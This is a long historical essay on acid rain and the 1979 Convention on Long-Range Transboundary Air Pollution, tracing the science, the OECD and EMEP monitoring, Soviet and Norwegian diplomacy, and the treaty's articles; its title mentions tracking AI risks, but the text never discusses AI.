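# The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution: East–West Environmental Cooperation and Joint Tracking of AI Risks

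## What was acid rain, and why could no country solve it alone?

States from both sides of the Cold War signed the Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution in Geneva in November 1979. The treaty first dealt with acid rain. Sulphur from power stations and factories in one country fell as acid in another, where it killed fish and corroded stone, and the countries that suffered most could do little about it at home.

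### From coal to acid

Coal and heavy oil contain sulphur, usually a few per cent by weight at most. When they burn, the sulphur joins with oxygen and leaves the chimney as sulphur dioxide, a colourless, choking gas. Smelters release the same gas, because many ores of copper, zinc, lead and nickel are compounds of metal and sulphur, and heating them drives the sulphur off. The quantities are large. According to *A chronology of global air quality*, a typical British power station built in the decades after 1952 burned 5 million tonnes of coal a year. If that coal held 1.5 per cent sulphur, the station put out roughly 75,000 tonnes of sulphur, or 150,000 tonnes of sulphur dioxide, since the oxygen doubles the weight. (Official figures sometimes count the sulphur and sometimes the gas, and anyone who mixes them up will be wrong by a factor of two.)

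Some of the gas settles on soil, leaves and buildings near the source. The rest oxidises into sulphuric acid over hours or days, partly through reactions driven by sunlight and partly inside cloud droplets. Nitrogen oxides from boilers and engines turn into nitric acid in much the same way. The acids reach the ground as dry particles and gas as well as in rain and snow, so specialists prefer the term "acid deposition".

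The same chronology gives a typical wind speed of ten metres a second in the lowest layer of the atmosphere, or about 860 kilometres a day. It puts the lifetime of airborne sulphur at a few days, the time in which about two-thirds of it drops out. At that wind speed, sulphur from London could reach Oslo in under a day and a half with much of it still in the air, though winds change direction and the actual journey is longer. Ottar (1976), in *Organization of long range transport of air pollution monitoring in Europe*, put the range at up to a few thousand kilometres.

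Whether acid rain does harm depends on the ground it falls on. Limestone neutralises acid, so a lake in limestone country can take in acid rain for decades with little change. Much of Scandinavia lacks this protection. Wetstone and Rosencranz (1983) explain in *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe* that glaciers scraped away much of Sweden's topsoil thousands of years ago and left granite and gneiss, which weather too slowly to neutralise much acid. Once the natural buffers run out, the water turns acidic and dissolves aluminium from the soil, and the aluminium damages the gills of fish. Ottar expected no such effects in the Alps, where the soil is rich in carbonate.

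The weather made the problem worse, because westerly and southerly winds carry pollution from Europe's industrial centres, pick up moisture over the sea and drop both on the Scandinavian peninsula. By the early 1980s, about 18,000 of Sweden's 85,000 lakes had become acidic. *Making a Model*, a history of Nordic environmental law, records Nordic observers' complaint that their region had become "Europe's dustbin".

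### The tall chimney

Before this, governments had treated sulphur dioxide as a problem of cities. In December 1952, fog mixed with coal smoke settled on London and killed more than 2,000 people in a week, according to hospital records that Semb cites in *Sulphur dioxide*. Later estimates of the full toll run to about 12,000. The Clean Air Act of 1956 dealt with smoke, because London depended on coal and only part of the sulphur could be removed before burning. Industry had to use the "best practicable means" of control. Semb writes that in practice this meant the more gas a plant emitted, the taller its chimney. New power stations were built in the countryside, often with 200-metre stacks, and none had equipment to remove sulphur dioxide until Drax, in Yorkshire, got it in 1988.

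The policy worked where pollution was being measured. Smoke and sulphur dioxide in London's air fell by 60 per cent between 1962 and 1975, helped by cleaner heating and the closure of old urban power stations. Yet Britain's total emissions kept rising into the 1960s. Tall chimneys removed none of the gas but released it high enough for the wind to dilute it before it reached the ground nearby. What did not come down nearby came down further away, often after it had turned into acid. To people at the time, the pollutants had simply "disappeared", according to *Air and the Environment* (2025) by AirClim, a Swedish environmental group that has followed the subject for decades. The fight against city smog thus helped cause the acid rain crisis, as AirClim's newsletter notes (2023). Other European countries built tall chimneys for the same reasons as Britain, and their designers did not consider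 the effects beyond the border.

### How the problem came to light

Scientists had known most of the facts about acid rain for a long time. Robert Angus Smith, a Scottish chemist who worked in Manchester, described the rain around the city in 1852 and used the term "acid rain" in a book twenty years later. Norwegian salmon catches fell in the early 1900s, and in 1927 Knut Dahl, a Norwegian professor, suggested acid water as a cause. In the early 1950s, a simple calculation of the sulphur entering and leaving British air showed that most of it blew offshore. This work drew little attention. According to *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019), Eville Gorham worked out much of the chain from emissions to acid lakes from 1955 onwards, and met what he later called a "thundering silence".

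Unlike his predecessors, the Swedish soil scientist Svante Odén had many years of measurements from across Europe. Luckily for him, his colleague Hans Egnér had started collecting rainwater in 1947 to find out how much fertiliser it brought to crops, and in the mid-1950s the scheme grew into the European Air Chemistry Network, with more than a hundred stations. Odén added a network for Scandinavian lakes and rivers in 1961. Together the records showed that a central area of very acid rain was spreading year by year, and that Scandinavian waters were turning acid too. Odén announced this in October 1967 in the newspaper *Dagens Nyheter*, in an article whose title accused the nations of Europe of "An Insidious Chemical Warfare". The full scientific report came out the next year.

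Within weeks the Swedish government took the matter to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of Western industrial countries. Most members of its air pollution committee thought sulphur dioxide was a local nuisance that tall chimneys would solve. According to Grennfelt (2018), in *Acid Rain*, the Swedish delegate, Göran Persson, felt he was losing the argument and, as a last resort, pointed out that radioactive fallout from Chinese nuclear tests had travelled from one continent to another. If fallout could travel that far, sulphur could presumably cross the North Sea. The committee agreed to look into it.

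Sweden also worked through the United Nations. In December 1967 it proposed a world conference on the environment, as Environment & Society Portal's *Only One Earth* recounts, and in June 1972 delegates from 114 countries met in Stockholm. For the conference, a small group of experts under the meteorologist Bert Bolin had prepared a Swedish case study on sulphur, Bolin (1971), *Air pollution across national boundaries*. It gave a first estimate of how much of Sweden's sulphur came from abroad, put the deaths that sulphur emissions caused in Sweden at 600 to 800 a year, and projected that half the country's lakes and rivers would reach a critical level of acidity within fifty years if emissions kept to their trend. Critics attacked parts of the study, but its account of sulphur crossing borders has held up. Nobody can check the projection, because emissions later fell steeply.

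The Stockholm conference also produced a declaration, and its Principle 21 became the standard text to cite in complaints about a neighbour's pollution. It makes states responsible for ensuring that nothing under their authority harms the environment of other countries or of areas that belong to no country, such as the high seas. Wetstone and Rosencranz rightly call the principle "laudable but vague". To invoke it against another country, Norway first had to show that the sulphur falling on its territory came from there.

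### The OECD programme of 1972–77

Eleven Western countries set out to measure that. Spain, Portugal and Italy stayed out because they thought the question did not concern them. The Norwegian Institute for Air Research (NILU) ran the programme under its director, Brynjulf Ottar. Hov and Grennfelt mention in *The legacy of the Nordic contributions to acid rain science and policy* that Ottar had earlier led research on the spread of war gases at a defence institute.

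*The LRTAP emission survey* (1974), named after the "Long Range Transport of Air Pollutants" programme, divided north-west Europe into squares of about 55 by 65 kilometres and estimated how much sulphur dioxide each released in 1973, allowing for seasonal differences. It warned that neither its sources nor its calculations were fully accurate. Meanwhile, about seventy ground stations recorded what was in the air and rain, and aircraft took samples higher up.

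A computer model linked the two sets of figures. *Long range transport of air pollutants as estimated by a trajectory model* (1975) describes how the modellers used wind data to trace the path of the air that arrived at a station every six hours. They then followed the same air forwards, calculating how much sulphur dioxide it picked up from each square it crossed, how much turned into sulphate and how much was lost to the ground. Finally, they compared the calculated concentration at the station with the measured one. No instrument could sort the sulphur by country of origin, but a model that matched the measurements reasonably well could, and the scientists called the resulting tables "blame matrices".

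The final report, published in 1977, found that air quality in every European country was "measurably affected by emissions from other European countries". NILU's *Long-range transport of air pollutants* concludes that a country could therefore do very little about acid rain through national measures alone.

The British government was not ready to accept its share of the blame. The report attributed about a quarter of the sulphur that fell on Norway in 1974 to Britain, and the minister Denis Howell told Parliament that this figure had "very wide margins of error" (Hansard, 1977). He had a point about the precision, given the caveats in the emission survey itself, but the uncertainty did not mean that Britain contributed nothing. Howell also said, correctly, that ground-level sulphur dioxide in British towns had fallen by 40 per cent in ten years. This did not help Norway, because the chimneys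 that helped to clean the air of British towns also sent sulphur abroad.

### Why an upwind state gains little from its own cuts

The countries best placed to stop acid rain had the least reason to, so better measurements would not have settled the matter. The clearest figures are from 2000, in a table by EMEP, the Convention's own monitoring programme, reprinted in *Clearing the Air* (Sliggers and Kakebeeke, 2004). Emissions had fallen a long way by then, but Britain was still upwind of Norway.

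Britain released 582,500 tonnes of sulphur in 2000. About 131,000 tonnes landed in Britain and 139,000 in other countries, and nearly all the rest went into the sea. Suppose, with invented prices, that preventing a tonne of sulphur emissions costs £300, and that every tonne landing on any country does £1,000 of damage. For each tonne it cut, Britain would pay £300 and avoid £225 of damage to itself. Its neighbours would avoid another £239. Europe as a whole would therefore gain £464 for £300 spent, but Britain, the only country able to make the cut, would lose money.

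Norway had the opposite problem. It received 74,300 tonnes of sulphur, of which only 3,700 came from its own sources. Eliminating all its own emissions would have reduced the sulphur falling on it by about 5 per cent, while halving Britain's would have reduced it by about 9 per cent. Norway released only 13,100 tonnes in all, so it could not offer its neighbours large cuts in return for theirs.

Sweden cut its sulphur dioxide emissions anyway, from about 900,000 tonnes in 1970 to 500,000 in the early 1980s. Between 70 and 80 per cent of the acid falling on Sweden still came from abroad, and two-thirds of Sweden's own sulphur dioxide came down in other countries, including the Soviet Union. Swedish officials valued the cuts partly because they gave Sweden some standing to ask other countries to do more.

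The costs and benefits of cutting emissions were disputed. SCOPE, an international committee of environmental scientists, estimated that cutting Europe's annual sulphur dioxide emissions from 60 million tons to 25 million would cost about $10 billion a year. The journal *Nature* called acid rain a million-dollar problem with a billion-dollar solution. Erik Lykke of the Norwegian environment ministry replied that this comparison counted the fish but left out the harm that emitting countries did to their own people, buildings and crops. According to Semb, a 1981 OECD study partly supported him. It found that the lost fish and timber were worth little in money, but that the damage to buildings and materials was comparable to the cost of cutting emissions. So an upwind state had something to gain from cutting its emissions, if it knew what sulphur was costing it at home. West Germany changed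 sides soon afterwards, when it began to fear for its own forests.

### Two blocs and one commission

An agreement among Western countries alone would have left out much of the sulphur. East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Poland had built their industry on poor, high-sulphur coal. By Semb's account, their emissions grew tenfold between 1960 and 1985, and by 1985 exceeded those of all the other countries of north-west Europe combined. Wetstone and Rosencranz name nine countries as substantial foreign sources of Sweden's acid, and four of them were in the Eastern bloc: the Soviet Union and its Warsaw Pact allies East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia.

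None of the four took part in the OECD programme, and its emission survey covered only north-west Europe. Ottar mentions an emission map for the whole continent, but the Eastern part can hardly have been more than an outsider's estimate. This made the estimates for Western countries uncertain too. West Germany's contribution, for example, could not be known reliably without knowing East Germany's. A station in Sweden measures all the sulphur that arrives but cannot identify where it came from. If a modeller sets Polish emissions too low, the calculated total falls short of the measured one, and the modeller must either leave the difference unexplained or attribute it to another country along the same wind path.

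The OECD could not ask the East for figures, because it had no Eastern members. The Stockholm conference had not brought the two sides together either, because Sweden refused visas to the East German delegates and the Soviet Union and its allies stayed away in solidarity, though they accepted the results at the UN General Assembly later that year. That left the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), a regional body in Geneva and the one economic organisation to which both blocs belonged, along with neutral countries such as Sweden, and the United States and Canada. With UNECE's support, experts from East and West met in Oslo in December 1974 to discuss a permanent monitoring system.

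Détente made cooperation easier. During this relaxation of tension in the 1970s, the two blocs signed agreements on arms and trade and, in 1975, the Helsinki Final Act, a broad political settlement with a chapter on the environment. Lars Björkbom, a Swedish diplomat who worked on the Convention, recalls in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that both sides wanted a subject on which they could cooperate with "little danger to the overall balance" between them; air pollution met that requirement.

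The 1979 Convention was a framework treaty, which commits its members to a general aim and provides for regular meetings, joint research and data exchange. Amounts and deadlines for cuts go into protocols, which are separate treaties under the framework that bind only the states that ratify them. A government that refuses any fixed reduction can therefore still join the framework and help measure the pollution. The first protocol to require cuts in sulphur followed in 1985.

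## Why did the Soviet Union want an environmental treaty?

The Soviet Union had sought the Geneva meeting where ministers signed the Convention in November 1979 for almost four years. Western governments had spent most of that time trying to postpone the meeting or make it smaller. In May 1980 the Soviet Union became the first country to ratify the Convention, though little in its record suggested that it would. It had stayed away from the Stockholm conference and kept the location of its industry secret. Soviet officials settled on acid rain as the subject some time after they had asked for the meeting.

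### The environment chapter of the Helsinki Final Act

Thirty-five states signed the Final Act in the summer of 1975. It had three "baskets": security; economics, science, technology and the environment; and humanitarian questions. In Sliggers and Kakebeeke, the Swedish diplomat Björkbom calls it a belated peace treaty after the Second World War, because it recognised the political changes that had followed the war. Moscow had long wanted that recognition. Western governments could now point to a Soviet signature when they complained about human rights.

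The environment had its own chapter in the second basket. The Senior Advisers to UNECE Governments on Environmental Problems, a committee founded in 1972, had spent several years preparing material for it. In the chapter, the signatories agreed to cooperate in controlling air pollution and its effects, including pollution carried over long distances. Willem Kakebeeke, a Dutch official who took part in the later negotiations, recalls that Norway in particular got long-distance pollution into the text. According to Valentin Sokolovsky, who negotiated for the Soviet Union, the chapter mentioned acid rain "only briefly".

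A brief mention was enough for Norway's purposes because both blocs had now accepted, at the highest political level, that cross-border pollution was a proper subject for cooperation. The Final Act also assigned UNECE to carry out some of its economic and environmental provisions, a role that soon became very important.

### Brezhnev's three congresses

A few months after Helsinki, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, proposed three "all-European congresses", on the environment, transport and energy. Participants' memoirs date the proposal differently, with Sokolovsky giving 1976 and Björkbom late 1975. NATO's *Decision Sheet* (1976), from a committee meeting that March, refers to a British paper on proposals Brezhnev had made at a party congress on 8 December. That must be December 1975, so Björkbom is right about the speech. Sokolovsky was probably thinking of spring 1976, when UNECE discussed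 the plan at its annual session at the Soviet government's request.

Parts of the plan were older than that. The British minister Evan Luard told Parliament in March 1977 that it developed proposals from the late 1950s (Hansard, 1977). A NATO paper (1973) on Soviet economic aims at the Helsinki conference mentions joint European projects in industry, energy, mining and transport. Energy and transport were thus established Soviet interests, and the environment appears to have been added later.

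At first Soviet officials were clearer about the format than about the contents. They outlined some possible subjects at UNECE's sessions in 1976 and 1977, but did not make detailed proposals for the environment congress until a letter of 5 July 1977, nineteen months after the speech. The Soviet delegate Nesterenko described the proposals two weeks later at the UN Economic and Social Council's *2076th meeting* (1977). Measures against pollution that crosses frontiers came first on the list, but the congress might also set up a European network of monitoring stations, prepare a convention on rivers and lakes, study technologies that produce little waste, and create a system for settling disputes between states. It could work in three stages, like the Helsinki conference.

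Moscow also wanted the congresses to be separate from existing organisations. Romano (2026), in *A Pan-European Economic Space with the European Community at Its Core*, quotes a Soviet letter of December 1976 that describes them as "special and independent international fora", beyond the scope of UNECE's current work. By July 1977 Nesterenko was offering UNECE an important part in organising them. By then it was clear that Western governments would accept a meeting only on those terms.

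### Why Western governments resisted

Some of the resistance was about human rights. According to Sokolovsky, politicians in several Western countries pointed to Soviet violations and dismissed the proposal as a propaganda manoeuvre. NATO's *Summary account of the meeting on 21st March, 1977* (1977) records that American officials similarly told their allies they saw no need for new commitments as long as the East had not carried out those it had made at Helsinki. They did not want a conference on the environment, even inside UNECE, but were prepared to listen to what other allies wanted.

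The nine members of the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, had a further reason to prefer UNECE to a new congress. The Soviet bloc refused to recognise the Community, but in UNECE the Community had observer status and good contacts with the secretariat. At a new congress, governments would negotiate the rules from scratch, and the Community would have to argue again for the right to take part. Its case would have been weak because its members had not given it exclusive powers over energy, transport or the environment. Romano reconstructs this reasoning from Community, UNECE and British files.

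The British representative explained at the NATO meeting that if the West flatly refused Brezhnev's proposals, the Soviet Union could accuse it of blocking the Final Act. The Nine therefore planned to reject the proposals but support an alternative from Janez Stanovnik, the head of UNECE's secretariat. He wanted any high-level meetings to take place within UNECE and wanted UNECE to have more authority. This would keep the matter under UNECE's control and reduce the Soviet proposals to a manageable size.

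In April 1977, according to UNECE's *Annual Report (10 April 1976-30 April 1977)* (1977), the member states asked Stanovnik to analyse which environmental topics might suit a high-level meeting, and put off the decision on holding one for a year. On transport and energy, they did little more than invite governments to study the Soviet proposal. A year later, they were arguing over whether the preparations were good enough. UNECE's *Annual Report (1 May 1977-22 April 1978)* (1978) records that supporters of the Soviet plan considered all the criteria met and wanted the meeting early in 1979. Others replied that Stanovnik's reports had left questions unanswered, and that a meeting had to offer some prospect of important decisions.

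The insistence on a concrete subject led Soviet experts to choose acid rain, which some Western governments cannot have intended. Sokolovsky recalls that their delegates would cooperate only on problems that had priority in all European countries, so the experts went looking for one. By April 1978 the supporters of the Soviet plan had cross-border air pollution among their main topics, and several of the more cautious delegations wanted the meeting to focus on it and produce a framework convention. This was much less comfortable for Britain and West Germany, two large emitters, than a general discussion of the environment. *Poisonous Skies* (Rothschild, 2019) describes how these two countries and France later rallied the rest of the Community against the Nordic treaty proposal, arguing that the research did not justify the cost.

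### Prestige and the defence of détente

The evidence for a political motive is strong. Moscow asked for a meeting at the highest possible level before it had a detailed agenda, and kept asking despite several refusals. The British representative at NATO thought the Soviets were using the proposals to advertise how well they were carrying out the second basket, and to link the proposals to their handling of the third. If so, the Soviets could answer any Western question about dissidents or emigration with a question about the environment congress.

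Soviet behaviour at Belgrade fits this reading. The Helsinki signatories met there from October 1977 to review what each had done since 1975. Romano found that the socialist delegations played down the review and refused to answer questions about practices at home. The Soviet delegation pressed for the final document to mention its three conferences, but the text issued in March 1978 did not. The campaign then returned to UNECE, where Czechoslovakia wrote in support of the conferences and seven other governments seconded it. Three of the seven were the Soviet Union, Soviet Ukraine and Soviet Belarus, which held separate seats and sent separate letters.

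Pollution was probably not the Soviet Union's main concern, since it bundled the issue with transport and energy and tried for a year to keep it out of the one body where experts from both blocs were already working on it. This doesn't prove that the Soviet Union was indifferent to the result.

### A safe subject

According to Björkbom, the Soviet Union chose the environment because it was the safe subject left for East–West talks. After 1975, he writes, neither side thought arms talks worthwhile, Moscow disliked the subject of human rights, and economic cooperation was making no progress, but both sides still feared losing contact altogether. He thinks that "strong environmental views" played little part in the Soviet proposal and that few of the Western governments that took it up had urgent environmental aims.

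Björkbom's account explains convincingly why the meeting took place. UNECE's mixed membership limited the fields in which it could work, as the Environment & Society Portal notes, and the environment was one of the few open to it. The account is less convincing about what Moscow wanted, because Moscow had asked for three congresses and did not single out the one on the safest topic. Romano shows that the Community made that choice when it decided to concede one conference for the sake of détente and eventually picked the environment. Björkbom also makes the Western response sound friendlier than it was. The NATO and Community papers from 1976 and 1977 support Sokolovsky's memory of long Western resistance.

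The subject also carried some risk. According to Rothschild, American diplomats came to fear that a bad outcome in the acid rain talks would weaken their negotiating position with the Soviets on nuclear security and human rights.

### Western technology

There is less evidence that Moscow was seeking Western technology. It certainly wanted trade and industrial cooperation, which NATO's 1973 paper identifies as central Soviet aims at Helsinki. At UNECE in 1978, most East European delegations presented the three high-level meetings as a step towards closer economic ties. At the NATO meeting in March 1977, the American representative warned that the Soviets might try to obtain even more technology from the West. But his warning was about an American idea for encouraging technology to flow from East to West, and he did not connect it with the environment congress.

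The item on low-waste technology in the Soviet letter of July 1977 is the closest link between the treaty and a Soviet interest in foreign technology. Better access to cleaner industrial processes would have been a welcome but secondary benefit, since the Soviet Union already had environmental agreements with the United States, France and Denmark and could ask for know-how through those. The congresses on energy and transport would have served Soviet industry better, yet the Soviet Union kept pursuing the environment meeting after those two had stalled.

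### Acid from the west

Sokolovsky gives a different kind of reason, which is that acid rain was harming the Soviet Union. When Soviet experts were looking for a subject, the Institute of Applied Geophysics, part of the Soviet weather service, made a preliminary study of acid rain. It found that the European part of the Soviet Union received several times more acid deposition from abroad than Soviet sources sent west across the border. Acid rain was also damaging farming in what are now Belarus, Lithuania, Latvia, Estonia and northern Ukraine, and in eleven regions of European Russia. The institute put the damage at more than $150 million a year.

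The direction of the imbalance is believable, because the prevailing winds that carried British sulphur to Norway also carried Polish, Czechoslovak and East German sulphur towards the Soviet Union. The figures are harder to assess, since Sokolovsky reports them from memory or notes a quarter of a century later and does not explain the method. As he words it, the damage estimate covers all the acid rain in those regions, including any caused by Soviet emissions. The estimate is also small compared with the $10 billion a year that SCOPE estimated a deep cut in Europe's sulphur emissions would cost, although the two figures measure different things and the Soviet one leaves out damage to forests, lakes, buildings and health.

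Even so, a country that receives more pollution than it sends abroad can gain from a treaty, particularly one that at first requires little more than research and reporting. The study gave Soviet officials an argument for taking up acid rain that they could use both at home and in Geneva. It cannot explain Brezhnev's speech, though, because Sokolovsky dates the study to after Western governments had rejected the original proposal. Pollution from abroad also does not fully explain why Moscow wanted a congress of all Europe, since several of the upwind sources were in allied countries and Moscow could have raised the matter with those allies directly.

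Sokolovsky and Björkbom therefore disagree less than they seem to. Björkbom explains why Moscow wanted a conference, and the papers from the time support him on that. Sokolovsky's evidence mainly concerns why the conference came to be about acid rain. Both men were participants writing for an anniversary volume, and Björkbom infers Soviet motives from the political situation without citing Soviet documents. Romano's files have a similar limit, because they show what Soviet officials wrote to other governments, which may differ from what they told one another.

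New York University's *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions* (2016) summarises Rothschild's finding, based on archival work, that the push for joint monitoring of air pollution came from Norwegian scientists and officials in the early and mid-1970s, and not from Brezhnev, as other historians had argued. The order of events supports her. The experts met in Oslo a year before his speech, and Norway had got its passage into the Final Act before he proposed anything.

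Norway also took care to distance itself from the Soviet proposals. At the NATO meeting in March 1977, its representative insisted that they had nothing to do with Norway's own plan for a UNECE meeting on harmonising emission controls. A month later, UNECE adopted a separate decision on transboundary air pollution, which listed harmonising emission control policies as an example of what governments could do. Early in 1978, Gro Harlem Brundtland, Norway's environment minister, visited the Soviet Union, and the two governments agreed to work together for a convention on acid rain. Sokolovsky explains that Norway put the idea forward because both governments knew how the Community's members reacted to proposals from Moscow.

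## How was the Convention negotiated, and what did it oblige states to do?

Norway and the Soviet Union were an unlikely pair of sponsors. Only a year before they began preparing a treaty together, Norway was telling its NATO allies that its plans were unrelated to Brezhnev's.

### The alliance of 1978

On her visit to the Soviet Union, Brundtland told her hosts that sulphur from abroad was ruining the fisheries in Norwegian and Swedish lakes, and that only a convention to reduce sulphur dioxide emissions would help. Sokolovsky recalls in Sliggers and Kakebeeke that the two sides then divided the work. Norway would persuade the other Nordic countries, the Soviet Union would persuade its allies, and both would press the Senior Advisers, UNECE's committee of environmental officials, to start drafting. Norway could hardly have persuaded the Soviet allies by itself, but it contributed a subject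 that it had studied for years and that nobody could dismiss as Soviet propaganda.

Erik Lykke presented the plan at the committee's next session. The Nordic and socialist delegations supported it, but the European Community delegations, led by Britain, France and West Germany, attacked it.

By Sokolovsky's account, the British delegation doubted that acid rain crossed borders at all. This went further than Denis Howell had in Parliament in 1977, when he disputed only the precision of Norway's figures. Norway and Sweden replied that several times more sulphur dioxide fell on them than they emitted. This was true of Norway, but the shares that Swedish officials gave in the early 1980s imply less than twice as much for Sweden. The Soviet delegation, whose government had carried out many nuclear tests, added that fallout from such tests had never stopped at borders. Göran Persson had made the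 same argument at the OECD ten years earlier.

France and West Germany argued that acid rain was not urgent for all European countries, since only a few were interested. This objection was consistent with Western delegates' earlier insistence on a problem that mattered to everyone. Those who disagreed cited Principle 21 of the Stockholm declaration, which makes states responsible for harm they cause abroad. They argued that countries whose sulphur crossed borders therefore had to help solve the problem, whether or not it troubled them at home.

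### What broke the opposition?

Denmark, a member of both the Community and the Nordic group, departed from the Community's position and supported a convention. UNECE then adopted what Sokolovsky calls a "diplomatically amorphous" formula, under which the Senior Advisers were to consider drafting one.

Sokolovsky gives two further reasons why the opponents gave way, but neither is convincing as he tells it. One is that the Green party criticised the West German government in the Bundestag, the federal parliament, because acid rain was damaging about half the country's forests. The Greens founded their federal party only in 1980 and first won seats in the Bundestag in 1983. Dieter Jost, a West German delegate from 1974, writes in the same volume that forest damage changed his government's attitude from 1982, and that even then the Green movement had no party at the federal level. Sokolovsky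 chaired the Convention's meetings in the early 1980s, when West Germany did change sides, and he has probably confused two sets of negotiations. Apart from the Greens' criticism, he describes no domestic pressure in 1978 and 1979 on the West German government, which accepted the Convention before it changed its mind about sulphur.

The other reason is the first results from EMEP, which reached the delegates at the end of 1978 and, in Sokolovsky's words, put the British "in a corner". They may well have done so, but they came too late to explain the decision to start drafting. Sokolovsky says that decision was made at the UNECE session after the results arrived. But the next annual session, in spring 1979, already approved complete drafts, and he himself describes intense bargaining over the text at the end of 1978. The results more likely helped the Nordic countries during the drafting.

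Recollections of the North American role also differ. Sokolovsky recalls the United States and Canada staying on the sidelines, anxious not to quarrel with either camp. Hans Martin, a Canadian government scientist, writes that Canada backed the Nordic countries from the start and hoped a convention would help in its own dispute with the United States over acid rain. Martin joined the work only in 1979, but his account fits what happened next. In August 1980, the two countries signed a memorandum on cross-border air pollution that cited their signing of the Convention as one of its justifications.

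### Doubts inside the Eastern bloc

Moscow had promised to get its allies to agree, but three of them were reluctant. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia, which burned the dirtiest coal in Europe, argued against any firm commitment to reduce sulphur dioxide because they did not know whether they could keep it.

The socialist delegations discussed this among themselves. They noticed that the three countries had much the same problems as the members of the Community, concluded that the talks would end in wording everybody could accept, and decided to support the Nordic side. The bloc risked little by doing so, because it could argue for strong commitments knowing that Britain and West Germany would weaken them. Sokolovsky does not say this outright, but it follows from the reasoning he reports. Hov and Grennfelt likewise read him as showing that a chance to magnify disagreements within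 the Community could influence the Soviet position. Kakebeeke, on the Dutch side, remembers that the Nordic proposals for concrete cuts received only "some support" from the Soviet Union.

The talks were slow. Western delegations, about three times as numerous as the Eastern ones, settled their disagreements in closed meetings and returned to the full session with a compromise, which the East did not always accept. Both sides had rigid instructions from their capitals. Early in 1979 they agreed on a framework convention and put off the arguments about figures.

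### The Community's signature

The European Community wanted to sign the Convention as a body, alongside its member states. The European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council on the Results of the Discussions* (1979) reports "stiff opposition" from the Soviet Union and other East European delegations, whose governments refused to recognise the Community. The Nordic countries, the other West European countries and the United States supported the Community's signing.

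Article 14 of the Convention settled the matter without naming the Community, by opening the treaty to "regional economic integration organizations" whose members belong to UNECE and which have the power to conclude agreements on the subject. Where such an organisation has that power, it exercises its members' rights and carries out their duties under the Convention, and the members may not exercise those rights individually. When Romania ratified the Convention in 1991, it stated that the article covered only organisations to which member states had transferred these powers.

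The Community's founding treaty did not provide for an agreement like this, so the Council of the European Communities had to base its *Council Decision of 11 June 1981 on the conclusion of the Convention* (1981) on article 235, a general clause for cases in which the Community had an aim but no specific power to pursue it.

None of these documents explains why Moscow gave way. The most likely reason is that Moscow had been asking for a high-level meeting for more than three years, and the Community's members could still have refused to hold one.

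### A declaration on waste

Sokolovsky writes that even with a treaty nearly ready, Western politicians would not agree to a grand meeting whose only result was the Convention, because it would look like a Soviet success. Soviet delegates therefore proposed a second document, a declaration on industrial processes that produce little or no waste. Sokolovsky believes the Western side agreed because it hoped nobody could finish such a text in 1979. A working group under a Soviet chairman, G. A. Yagodin, finished it on time.

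The dates confirm that the negotiations moved quickly. UNECE's annual session, which ran from 27 March to 27 April 1979, approved the drafts of the Convention and the declaration together and called the high-level meeting for November. Lawyers and linguists settled the final wording in June. The supposed Western calculation is harder to believe, because low-waste technology had been on the Soviet list since July 1977 and a UNECE seminar in Paris had defined the term in 1976, so Yagodin's group had earlier work to build on.

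The declaration committed states to little. The draft attached to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the Conclusion of the Convention* (1979) recommends research, recycling, more durable products and an international data bank, and singles out industries such as paper, steel, chemicals and fertilisers. Technology transfers were to go through existing commercial channels, and the data bank had to respect trade secrets. Soviet factories would therefore have to buy cleaner equipment on the same terms as before, which gives little support to the suspicion that the Soviet Union was after Western know-how.

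With two documents to sign, the Soviet Union got its meeting, though for ministers and not, as it had wished, for heads of government.

### What the articles required

Only two articles deal directly with cutting pollution. Under article 2, the parties "shall endeavour to limit" air pollution and, as far as possible, gradually reduce and prevent it. The article sets no quantity, deadline or base year, so a government whose emissions had risen could still say it had tried. Article 6 commits each party to develop the "best policies and strategies", particularly for new and rebuilt plants, and to use the best available technology. But the technology has to be "economically feasible" and the controls compatible with "balanced development", and each government decided for itself what those terms meant. Britain ratified in 1982 and its big coal-fired power stations kept releasing untreated sulphur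 dioxide for years afterwards, but it would have been hard to prove that this broke the treaty.

The duties to consult were firmer. Under Article 5, a country that suffers from long-range pollution, or runs a significant risk of it, can request consultations with the source country, which must hold them at an early stage. This right also covers planned activities, so Norway could insist on discussing a British power station before it was built, but could not block it. The parties must also review their policies together and cooperate in research on control technology, measuring instruments, models of how pollution travels, and damage to health, crops, forests and lakes.

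Article 8 requires governments to exchange available information, including the cost of controlling emissions, the damage that can be traced to pollution from abroad, and any major change in policy or industry likely to alter the flow of pollution across borders. For sulphur, governments can report either emissions by map square or the amounts that cross their borders. The second option let the Soviet Union keep the location of its industry secret. Because the article covers only "available" information, a government does not have to supply a figure it has never collected.

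Article 9 brought EMEP, by then two years old, into the Convention. Rothschild (2016) argues that worries about national security and about sharing data with the enemy strongly influenced the network, and the article's terms seem to fit that argument. Joining is "desirable" but not compulsory. Each country sets up the stations on its own territory and collects the data under its own jurisdiction, so foreign inspectors have no right to visit. As a safeguard, governments must make their methods of calculation available for regular review, including the models behind any figures for pollution crossing a border. Other countries could therefore examine how a Soviet figure was calculated, even if they could not see all the inputs.

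Article 10 set up the Executive Body, the parties' annual meeting. It reviews how the parties carry out the Convention and may appoint working groups on its "implementation and development".

### What the negotiators left out

The Nordic countries had proposed concrete cuts. According to Kakebeeke, most Western governments rejected them because they did not believe that the East would keep such a promise. Britain and West Germany were no doubt also concerned about the cost of keeping it themselves. What remained of the sulphur proposals went into a separate resolution. The European Commission explained to the member states that this resolution contained points the parties could not agree to put in the binding treaty. The signatories pledged in the resolution to apply the Convention provisionally until it entered into force, and to give the "highest priority" to a document setting out each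 country's policies against sulphur pollution.

The Convention also "does not contain a rule on State liability", as a footnote to the word "damage" in article 8 states. Article 1 defines long-range pollution as coming from so far away that individual sources generally cannot be told apart, which makes it difficult to hold a particular power station responsible for a particular dead lake. These provisions gave Norway no route to compensation, but they also gave governments less reason to fear that reporting how much sulphur they sent abroad would help a neighbour claim damages. In a dispute, article 13 required the parties to negotiate or find another method acceptable to both, so neither could take the other to court against its will.

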